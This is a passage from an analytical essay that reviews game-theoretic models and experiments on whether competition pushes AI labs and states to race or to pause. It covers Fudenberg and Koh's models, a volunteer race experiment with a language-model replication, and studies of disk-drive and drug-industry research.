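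When one state is ahead, it can choose to pause while the other races. Suppose W is 1, uncertainty is 0.1 and C is 3, and the lead is a third larger than the boost that racing gives. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard races because doing so against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this outcome "subversion". A laggard that would have given up against a racing leader may therefore try to overtake a paused one.

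Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives another reason why shared danger may restrain only the leader. In the model, each player decides how far to push a technology, and everyone suffers if anyone crosses an unknown threshold. The danger therefore depends only on how far the leader pushes. Players who are behind can catch up without adding to it, but the leader adds to it with every further step. In equilibrium, all the players push equally far, and the one keenest to win determines how far.

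In Polborn's main model, players choose how loosely to restrict the technology, at no direct cost. He also considers costly investment, which is closer to the claim about AI labs. Players who care about winning roughly equally still choose the same level of investment, but those who care much less may stay behind. High costs can also keep everyone below the maximum, even when a technological lead is likely to decide the contest.

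In his numerical example, the players value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. With two players, the chance of a catastrophe is about 7% if a lead is moderately decisive and 42% if it is far more decisive. With five players, the figures are about 4% and 32%. Extra players reduce the danger because a small push is less likely to beat several rivals than one. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but everyone pushing to the limit is always an equilibrium too, because restraint by one player would neither reduce the danger nor help it win.

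### More firms and larger budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Polborn's earlier model has no such budget, so a player doesn't have to take resources from safety to go faster.

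Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. To illustrate with figures that are not theirs, suppose a safe win is worth 100 and doom is worth −300 to every firm. If the risk of doom is 20%, winning is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If more competition pushes the risk to 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that leaves the race to an equally risky rival expects −90, so it would still rather win.

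UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda on why firms keep going: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they joined the race. The same logic applies in Tan's suicide region, but here firms enter that region because the market has become crowded.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can do more safety work while also moving faster. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Capping every lab's computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with few labs. UChicago Harris reports that the economists see merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

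A firm in this model has a fixed amount to spend, so fear of doom can change how it divides its budget but not the budget's size. A lab that invests up to its cap may therefore still be pacing itself, if it spends enough of that money on safety.

The model also gives firms a selfish reason to slow down. If one can convincingly commit itself to moving more cautiously, its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all of them may be better off. That could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since common rules would relieve them of pressure to cut safety. (Fudenberg and Koh work out when mutual restraint can last once labs can react to each other.)

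### Whether racing defeats itself

If restraint can influence a rival, someone who fears losing may still do better not to race. Katzke and Futerman make this argument about states. They point out that anyone who thinks superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces should also fear losing control of it. A state close to building it would invite attack from rivals trying to stop the project. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country.

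Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with a game in which two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0, although their printed table swaps these two numbers. With the payoffs in the text, a state does better by holding back if the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work.

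But their own example shows how a frightened state could still decide to build. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, with equally bad results. Building is then the smaller risk. To change the decision, an agreement would have to cut the 20% to below 10%, but not to zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who likewise think that racing hurts the racer, list five kinds of catastrophe, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the system and preventive war. They argue that a technical solution to AI alignment would by itself remove only the risk of AI takeover. They also argue that racing slows safety research relative to capabilities. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI systems before the next replaces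 it.

Racers reply that holding back wouldn't remove these dangers. They argue that if a rival is racing anyway, most of the risk already exists, so joining adds little risk and makes the rival less likely to dominate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the usual framing, sums up this view as "if we don't build it, then they will".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. Writing in 2025, they saw no race to AGI yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers released the weights of many frontier models. But they take no position on what an actor should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, which is the case that worries the racers most.

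The answer also works less well for companies. Low government investment is evidence only about states, and leading AI developers say they are already racing. States can also threaten to sabotage a rival's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might buy time, but at the risk of military escalation. A lab can't make a comparable threat. It has to hope that its restraint will influence other labs or governments, or that its own caution will reduce the danger even if nobody follows.

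If racing adds a lot to the danger, the racers' reply still holds only if they are very sure that their rivals will race too. In the RAND example, where accelerating brings a gain of 16, a shared loss of 1,000 would make restraint the better choice if there were even a 2% chance that the rival would also hold back. But that loss is only the expected harm that acceleration adds. If racing raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the disaster itself has to be a loss of 100,000 for the expected harm to reach 1,000. A lab leader can therefore believe that AI might kill everyone and still choose to race, if he thinks his lab's speed makes little difference to whether it does.

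## Letting labs watch and answer each other over time

A lab leader who thinks his own speed hardly affects the danger might still slow down if doing so would change what his rival does next year. Most models of shared danger can't represent this because each lab chooses only once. Real labs can speed up, slow down and react to each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models the choice as a continuing one.

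### Choosing a speed at every moment

Two labs each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research is enough to prevent disaster while the more capable lab is at or below a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Above the threshold, both labs face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time), which may grow as the leader's capability rises further above it. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits.

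Until then, a lab with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

so its own progress raises its profit by a proportion α, and its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller proportion β. It discounts future profits at a rate r.

In this model, development costs nothing and each extra bit of speed is worth as much as the last. So if a little speed is worth the danger, full speed is too, and if it isn't, the lab should pause. The exception is a lab exactly on the threshold, whose best speed can be g, because going faster would bring danger and going slower would give up profit without improving safety. In the simple contest, a lab may stop partway to its cap because returns diminish. The jump to full speed here comes from assuming that returns don't diminish, so it isn't evidence that a real lab gains by going to its limit.

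Which outcome is stable depends on how the danger compares with the gains from speed. Because the hazard may rise during the race, the model uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

If both labs race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, so each lab's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this figure, the extra growth is worth the danger even to two labs that trust each other completely, and racing is an equilibrium while permanent pacing is not.

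If a lab's rival will race anyway, the rival's progress hurts the lab equally whether it races or paces. Racing instead of pacing makes the lab's own profit grow faster by (1 − g)α, so racing is the best response to racing as long as the effective hazard is no higher than that. Above this second cutoff, a lab in the lead would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slowed down, so of the two equilibria, only pacing remains.

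Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If the effective hazard is 0.9 and r = 3, then for two level labs on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to each and racing forever 0.345, measured against each lab's current rate of profit. Both labs would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race.

The game underlying *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same pattern when players must either always play safe or always play unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk is below about 51.5%, both are stable from there up to about 92.1%, and only safe play is stable above that.

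Labs give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from ½ to ¾, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is then high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. But if the danger starts at zero on the threshold and rises slowly enough beyond it, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs can. The model also takes g as given, whereas a real lab could move researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the race and raise the threshold faster.

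Labs can also wait too long to pause. Suppose two equally advanced labs are already above the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9. Pausing doesn't remove what they have already built, so the hazard continues while they wait for safety to catch up. By the model's formulas, waiting is worthwhile only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, both labs do better to keep racing, even though a disaster would occur after about 1.1 units on average.

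These figures can't be converted into months. The model lets joint racing raise labs' profits forever, so payoffs are finite only if labs discount the future faster than those profits grow. The model therefore poorly describes companies in a boom, whose revenue has recently been growing threefold a year or more.

### Why slowing down alone may not work

Suppose the effective hazard is still 0.9, and one lab is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, while its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

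Whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on how the follower responds. If the follower then paces too, the leader's payoff is 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing. If the follower keeps racing whatever the leader does, pacing gives the leader a short period of safety but loses it the lead. The leader then gets 0.3396 by pacing until the labs are level and then racing, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

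The follower can't stop the race by slowing down either. The danger depends on the more capable lab, so a slower follower doesn't reduce it. A slower follower also takes longer to catch up, which makes waiting for it less attractive to the leader. For the follower, the danger cancels out much as it does in Tan's model.

This seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that rivals slow down if one company convincingly commits to more caution. In their model, when one company slows down, its rival's best balance between speed and safety changes. In the racing equilibrium here, each lab expects the other to race whatever happens, so one lab's caution gives the other no reason to change. A lab leader who wants a slowdown has to slow their own lab and also change what the rival expects.

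Suppose both labs pace until either one races, after which both race forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, at a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, this threat is credible and can sustain pacing. A lab that cheats gains a brief advantage but then faces a permanent race. The fear of falling behind therefore holds labs back instead of pushing them to full speed, provided that each can see when the other has cheated.

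### Progress that rivals cannot see

To represent internal systems that rivals can't see, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a deployment lag L: a system becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only some time after the lab has built it. (L stood for the loss from losing in earlier sections.)

Suppose both labs have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after L units of time, when the first system that is too capable comes out. By then the cheat is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival races in response, but neither lab can go faster than full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game.

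With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.377 if the lag is 0.25, and 0.410 if it is 1. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it survives only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. The limit depends on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
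| 1.0 or more | no limit |

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because the race that follows detection hurts the cheating lab more. Shortening the delay before cheating is detected makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since all labs racing is also an equilibrium, however long or short the delay.

The real limit is probably stricter, because the model assumes that a hidden system neither helps nor harms anyone until the lab deploys it. A real lab can use its best internal system to speed up its research, so its secret lead could grow faster than (1 − g)L.

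A lab could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator examine its internal models and publish the findings. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already done something similar, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how fast they were progressing. The companies could not veto the public report.

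But METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start operating inside the companies without permission, not whether anyone was breaking an agreement on speed. Any company could have left the pilot without outsiders finding out, and each could redact its own information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, though a lab would need such comparisons to check on a rival. The assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, so even a complete report would have been about two months out of date.

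### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

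In the August 2026 draft of that paper, labs advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a lab that stops can't restart. It goes on earning money from what it has built, though a rival that continues will eat into its profits. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it disappears once both labs have stopped. (Anthropic's 2026 delay to training its next model, which was temporary, was not a stop in this sense.)

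Suppose first that each lab sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find a ceiling on how far the technology can go. It is the point at which a lab level with its rival would rather stop, even if it believed, too optimistically, that the rival would stay where it is. At that point, the hazard is as large as the rate at which further progress would raise the lab's profits.

A lab that reaches the ceiling knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival would then face a frozen competitor, so it would stop too. Each lab can therefore end the race by stopping at the ceiling, and neither goes further. The argument also works for more than two labs. The race always goes at least as far as a lab would push the technology if its rival had stayed at its starting point.

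In one example, two labs divide a market that grows as the technology improves. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. If each lab always gets half the market, both stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If the more advanced lab gets a larger share, they can go on to about 3.5, but they still stop.

An AI race can have a ceiling and still probably end in disaster. With these numbers, the chance of a disaster before the labs stop is about 22% at a level of 1.0 and 78% at 3.5.

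Now suppose a lab learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The lab that stops first gives up progress while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival notices. Each lab would like both to stop but would rather stop second, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

In the paper's main numerical example of delayed news, the hazard is constant and a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the labs never stop. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to each lab, relative to its current profit, and stopping together is worth 10. A lab that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74.

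With these payoffs, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average wait for news is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that it makes sense for a lab to stop first even if the news will probably come too late. So two labs that both understand the danger, and know this about each other, can stop even with very poor monitoring.

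The labs may still delay. Near the ceiling, a lab that holds out until its rival concedes gains extra progress only for the time the news takes to arrive (the detection lag), while every moment of delay hurts both labs. In the example, holding out successfully is worth about 7.5 times the average detection lag when that lag is short, and each unit of joint delay brings a loss of 7.5. Waiting much longer than the lag therefore isn't worthwhile, so quicker detection leaves less room for delay.

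### Whether the rival will ever stop

The model so far assumes that each lab knows its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops. They call such a lab "crazy", but a lab that sincerely believes the danger is small would act the same way. A lab that counts on its rival to be rational is therefore also counting on it to see the same danger.

Two rational labs can coordinate in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news, or both can stop on an agreed date. An agreed date gives each lab a new way to cheat, which is to wait to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped. This protects it from stopping alone if the rival never stops.

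Faster detection affects the two methods in opposite ways. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because a lab that waits for proof doesn't have to wait as long. Their formulas give these minimum levels of trust for the same example:

| Average detection lag | Chance that the rival is rational needed to stop on an agreed date | Chance needed to stop first |
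|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

When detection is slow, as in the first two rows, the outcome depends on how much trust there is. If trust is too low for labs to stop even on an agreed date, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is high enough for them to stop on an agreed date but not for one lab to stop first, both an immediate joint stop and an endless race are equilibria. If it is high enough for a lab to stop first, rational labs will probably stop.

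Suppose a lab thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. With an average lag of 4, it could honour an agreed date for stopping. If better monitoring cut the lag below about 2.3, both labs would prefer to wait for proof, so neither would ever stop. Stopping first would become worthwhile only if the lag fell below about 0.56. Better monitoring that left the lag between those two values would therefore make disaster certain.

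The example is extreme because the lab is 92% sure its rival will never stop. Most of the trust levels in the table are low because the danger is so high and a joint stop is so valuable. Labs that are less worried about the technology need more trust in each other to stop first. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a lab facing an average lag of 2 would need 38% trust, up from about 17%.

When trust is high, the chance that two rational labs race forever is at most (m/q)², where q is the odds that the rival is rational and m is the minimum odds needed to stop first. With an average lag of 2 and even odds, that is about 4%. But trust helps only if the rival is in fact rational. If each lab actually has a 50% chance of being one that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, in which case the danger never ends.

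When labs can watch each other over time, a small chance of meeting a committed racer doesn't have to push them all to maximum investment, as it could in the cascade of beliefs. A rational lab can learn from its rival's behaviour and respond to it.

Jack Clark of Anthropic concluded from an earlier draft of the paper that companies would have to share information about their AI development and have tools to verify both that information and any slowdown, much as in nuclear arms control (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). That seems right for labs that already have some trust in each other. For labs with very little trust, the model suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could backfire, and that they would first need grounds to believe the rival takes the danger seriously.

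### Letting the rival go first

A lab may also hold back to see what happens to its rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its system now, or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it after the first accident. If the two systems are similar, one firm's accident is also a warning to the other.

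A firm that waits can run its own tests, which catch some unsafe systems, and learn from its rival's experience. But if the rival deploys first and its system is safe, the rival keeps most of the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two systems share any flaw and have a 60% chance of being unsafe. A safe monopoly earns 1 per period, and an accident costs a monopolist 1. (Firms that deploy together share both.) Here is what one firm can expect in two versions of the game:

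| | Tests catch 75% of unsafe systems; first mover keeps 60% of the market | Tests catch 90%; first mover keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It deploys, the rival waits | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| It waits, the rival deploys | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Both wait | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The second version is a prisoner's dilemma that leads to early deployment, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both deployed. Each wants the other to take the risk and reveal whether the technology is safe.

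If the first mover keeps 85% of the market in the second version instead of 90%, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute the resulting rush to FOMO, the fear of missing out. The fear of falling behind does produce a race here, but only because each firm expects the other to deploy early.

In their wider analysis, the typical problem at lower risk is that firms rush. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical problem becomes that each firm waits for the other to go first. Eventually the technology is so risky that neither firm wants to go first, and neither should. They judge these outcomes by the firms' joint profits. The public might be better off if both firms waited even when going ahead would raise those profits, because the firms don't pay for all the harm they cause.

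A lab can learn from a rival's accident only if it survives that accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the first disaster ends both labs' profits, so neither gains from having watched. Waiting to see what happens to a rival makes sense when a company can fix the fault or withdraw the product, but much less sense when the danger is a loss of control. A lab could also let its rival deploy first while still spending up to its budget cap on research for the next system.

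## Checking the argument against experiments and earlier technology races

The models differ on what a lab does when it falls behind. Under the discouragement effect it cuts its investment, while in Doraszelski's model it eventually does more research than the leader. The argument from fear works only if a lab behaves roughly as in Doraszelski's model, or at least spends to its limit once a rival draws level. No one can run a controlled experiment on AI labs, so the evidence here comes from experiments in which volunteers raced each other for small sums of money, and from economists' studies of how disk-drive makers and drug companies responded to their rivals.

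### An AI race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

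A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not.

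In the 10% condition, which they added later, the figure was 64.0%. That difference is hard to interpret because they ran the conditions at different times and with different mixes of nationalities. It is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, in which Domingos and Han looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice vary with each factor, on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their opponent's last move (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For someone who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance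 of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Even this result depends on the method. Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of regression that allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout the race. With it, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and p rises to 0.057, so some of the apparent imitation may be a difference between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. In the fullest model, the coefficient on a player's lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. Without the player's first move in the model, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Both coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients in the fullest model add up to about +0.2, so players who were ahead were more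 likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, there is no reliable relationship between a player's position and choosing Unsafe.

The evidence is considerably weaker than the paper's title implies, though fear of falling behind could still be at work. Playing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who like playing Unsafe, and their habits could hide the effect of fear.

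Even a robust effect would be about safety choices, not research budgets. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback also hurt only the player whose Unsafe choices had caused it, whereas the AI catastrophe people worry about would be shared.

Falling behind was also not catastrophic in this game, because losers missed the prize but kept their points from each round and faced no setback. When the maximum risk was 90%, losing could even be better than tying. If the opponent always plays Unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, a player who also always plays Unsafe will tie, which is worth 6.8 points after allowing for the risk. A player who opens with Safe and then copies the opponent finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6. At a maximum of 60%, tying is worth 27.2 and beats losing. People still chose Unsafe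 more than half the time at 90%. They may have disliked losing for its own sake or misjudged the odds. An experimenter would have to vary how much the loser suffers to test whether a catastrophic loss makes people race.

### The same race between language models

In August 2026, a group that included Domingos and Han repeated the game with language models as players. Before interpreting any moves, their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, tests whether a model can follow the game. The researchers collected 685 answers to questions about the game from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and made no mistakes looking up the payoffs for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, correctly updated it after a move 22% of the time, and correctly calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

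Changes that should have made no difference also affected Qwen's play. When the researchers gave it a short table of each move's immediate consequences, it played Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the confidence intervals overlap. They also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in several stories. The story changed Qwen's moves only when P stood for Safe.

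The researchers did not run the same audit on the seven models they compared with people, so we don't know whether those models kept track of the race. Their behaviour varied widely. Over the first five rounds, the models that played Unsafe least often were GPT-5-nano (17% of the time), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%). GPT-5.4-nano played it 54% of the time, close to the 56% for people, and three Gemini models played it between 73% and 83% of the time.

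The models also responded differently to risk. This table gives the rate of Unsafe play at each maximum risk, with people's choices counted from the second round. It also includes a prediction from Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, which simulates a population whose members tend to copy strategies that earn more.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
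| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

In the simulated population, Unsafe play almost disappears when the risk is 90%, but people still played Unsafe far more often than that. Domingos and Han got closer to the human figures by making the copying in the simulation much noisier. The three Gemini models did play more safely as the risk rose, and Claude Opus 5 went from almost always playing Unsafe at 10% to almost never playing it at 90%.

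GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but seems to have followed different rules. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. For people, the program gave 48% of the weight to the opponent's last move and 14% to the gap between the players. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 7% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, with 51% on the opponent's last move. The program predicted Claude Sonnet 5's moves well, but it was only slightly better than guessing for people and GPT-5.4-nano, so the percentages for those two explain little of how they behaved.

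In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was in the lead (20%), as the title of the human study would suggest. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed (50% when last, 63% when in the lead). The researchers suspect that those players were in the lead because they had often played Unsafe, a difficulty that also arises in the human data. The executive's description affected play far more than position did. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

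The repetition therefore mostly shows how language models respond to prompts. It adds no independent evidence that falling behind makes people or companies less careful.

### Experiments on how much to invest

Other experiments come closer to testing the claim because players choose how much to invest. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, which predicts that leaders invest more than followers when progress is uncertain. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the model predicted. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

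One of Zizzo's results does fit the argument from fear. Players who were tied invested more as they neared the end of the race. But investment generally rose with progress, for reasons the experiment didn't explain, and this pattern may account for the result. Followers who were close behind kept up with the leader, but this doesn't show that being behind made them invest more.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment with a larger gap between leaders and followers. Each of 94 people ran ten races, with a new randomly drawn opponent each time, for a total of 470 races. In each round, a player invested 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 points. Each unit added one point of knowledge, and if both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's work. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20.

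The theory behind this game resembles the step model by Fudenberg and colleagues: level players should both invest the maximum, and a follower two or more points behind should quit, leaving the leader to invest 1. Kassab and Xie started some races level and gave one player a lead of two or four points in the others. Half of each person's races began with a long way to go, and half began near the finish. This was the average investment per round, on the scale from 0 to 2:

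| Position at the start of the round | Long races first: first five | Long races first: last five | Short races first: first five | Short races first: last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.63 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Ahead | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| Behind | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Players who were level invested between 81% and 92% of the maximum, which is the best experimental support for the idea that close rivals push each other towards their limits. But the maximum was fairly cheap relative to the prize. Investing the maximum of 2 in every round of a long race from a level start cost 4.8 points if the opponent did the same, and the prize was about four times that. In the simple contest, which has different rules, two equal labs also reach their caps when the prize is four times the cost of investing the maximum. If the maximum had cost far more relative to the prize,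 level players might have stopped well below it.

Followers invested the least in every column. In theory, a player two or more points behind should invest nothing, but followers still invested something, so people give up less readily than the models predict. This persistence seems to fade with experience. Followers invested less in their last five races than in their first five, both when the races had become longer and when they had become shorter, though the drop in the shorter races was just short of significance (p = 0.052). They had good reason to cut back, since players who started a race ahead won it about 95% of the time.

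The difference between the two experiments is roughly what patent-race theory would predict. In Zizzo's game, progress was uncertain, so a follower could catch up through luck. In Kassab and Xie's game, each unit of investment brought a known amount of progress, and a follower could catch up only if the leader eased off. AI research is probably closer to Zizzo's game, because no one knows in advance which training idea will work. A lab slightly behind is therefore more likely to keep pace with the leader, but neither experiment suggests that it will outspend the leader.

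Kassab and Xie also found that people invested more after a round in which both players had gained the extra point. They take this as a sign that benefiting from a rival's knowledge encourages investment. But a player gained the extra point only by having invested in the previous round, so another possible explanation is that some people simply keep investing.

Kassab and Xie's review of earlier work includes two more relevant experiments. In Aghion and colleagues (2018), stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more in research and firms that lagged to invest less. In Silipo (2005), players could cooperate on research, and those who started level were more likely to do so at first but stopped as they approached the finish. Together with Zizzo's result for level players, these results give some support to the idea that rivals compete hardest when they are close both to each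 other and to the goal.

A competitor that is behind may take more risks instead of spending more. Domingos and Han cite a series of tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. Taking a risk can be a cheaper way to catch up than increasing the budget. If lagging labs behave like this, the danger would be that they cut corners, and their research spending could stay flat or fall.

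### Disk drives and drug research

Volunteers playing for a few pounds or dollars may not behave like companies. Computer disk drive manufacturers were in a clear technological race, each trying to bring out better drives than its rivals. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. He allowed for the technology's scope for improvement, limits on firms' financing, and entry to and exit from the industry. The effect was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and when many new firms were entering. Lerner expected this, because competition with any particular rival may matter less in those conditions.

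Of these studies, Lerner's comes closest to the prediction that laggards try harder. But he measured innovation, and a firm that is behind may innovate more without spending more, since it can often copy or improve on what the leader has done.

The leader may also have its own reasons to go slowly. Igami (2013) studied why established disk-drive makers adopted new technology later than new entrants did between 1981 and 1998. The established firms had strong reasons to move first and could innovate more cheaply than entrants. But a new drive would take sales from their existing ones, and Igami estimates that this explains at least 51% of the delay. His result doesn't fully explain Lerner's, because established firms aren't always the technological leaders, but it suggests that laggards can seem eager to innovate partly because the firms ahead of them are protecting old products. If so, the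 pattern would be weaker among AI labs that lose little by replacing their own models.

The most direct test of whether companies match each other's research spending comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether winner-takes-all competition becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm spends too much. People had often cited the drug industry as a prime example of such a race. Cockburn and Henderson used internal data from ten major drug companies, covering more than 17 years. The data were broken down by research programme, so they could compare what different firms spent on the same kind of problem.

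If rivals drove each other's spending, their budgets for similar programmes should rise and fall together. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between firms' investment levels, and even that disappeared when they allowed for scientific opportunity. Firms seemed to be responding to the same openings in science and the same demand for drugs, rather than to each other. Cockburn and Henderson also found no correlation between firms in period-to-period changes in investment or in a measure of "news" about investment. A firm's spending on a programme depended heavily on what it had spent before, which may mean research budgets are expensive to change quickly.

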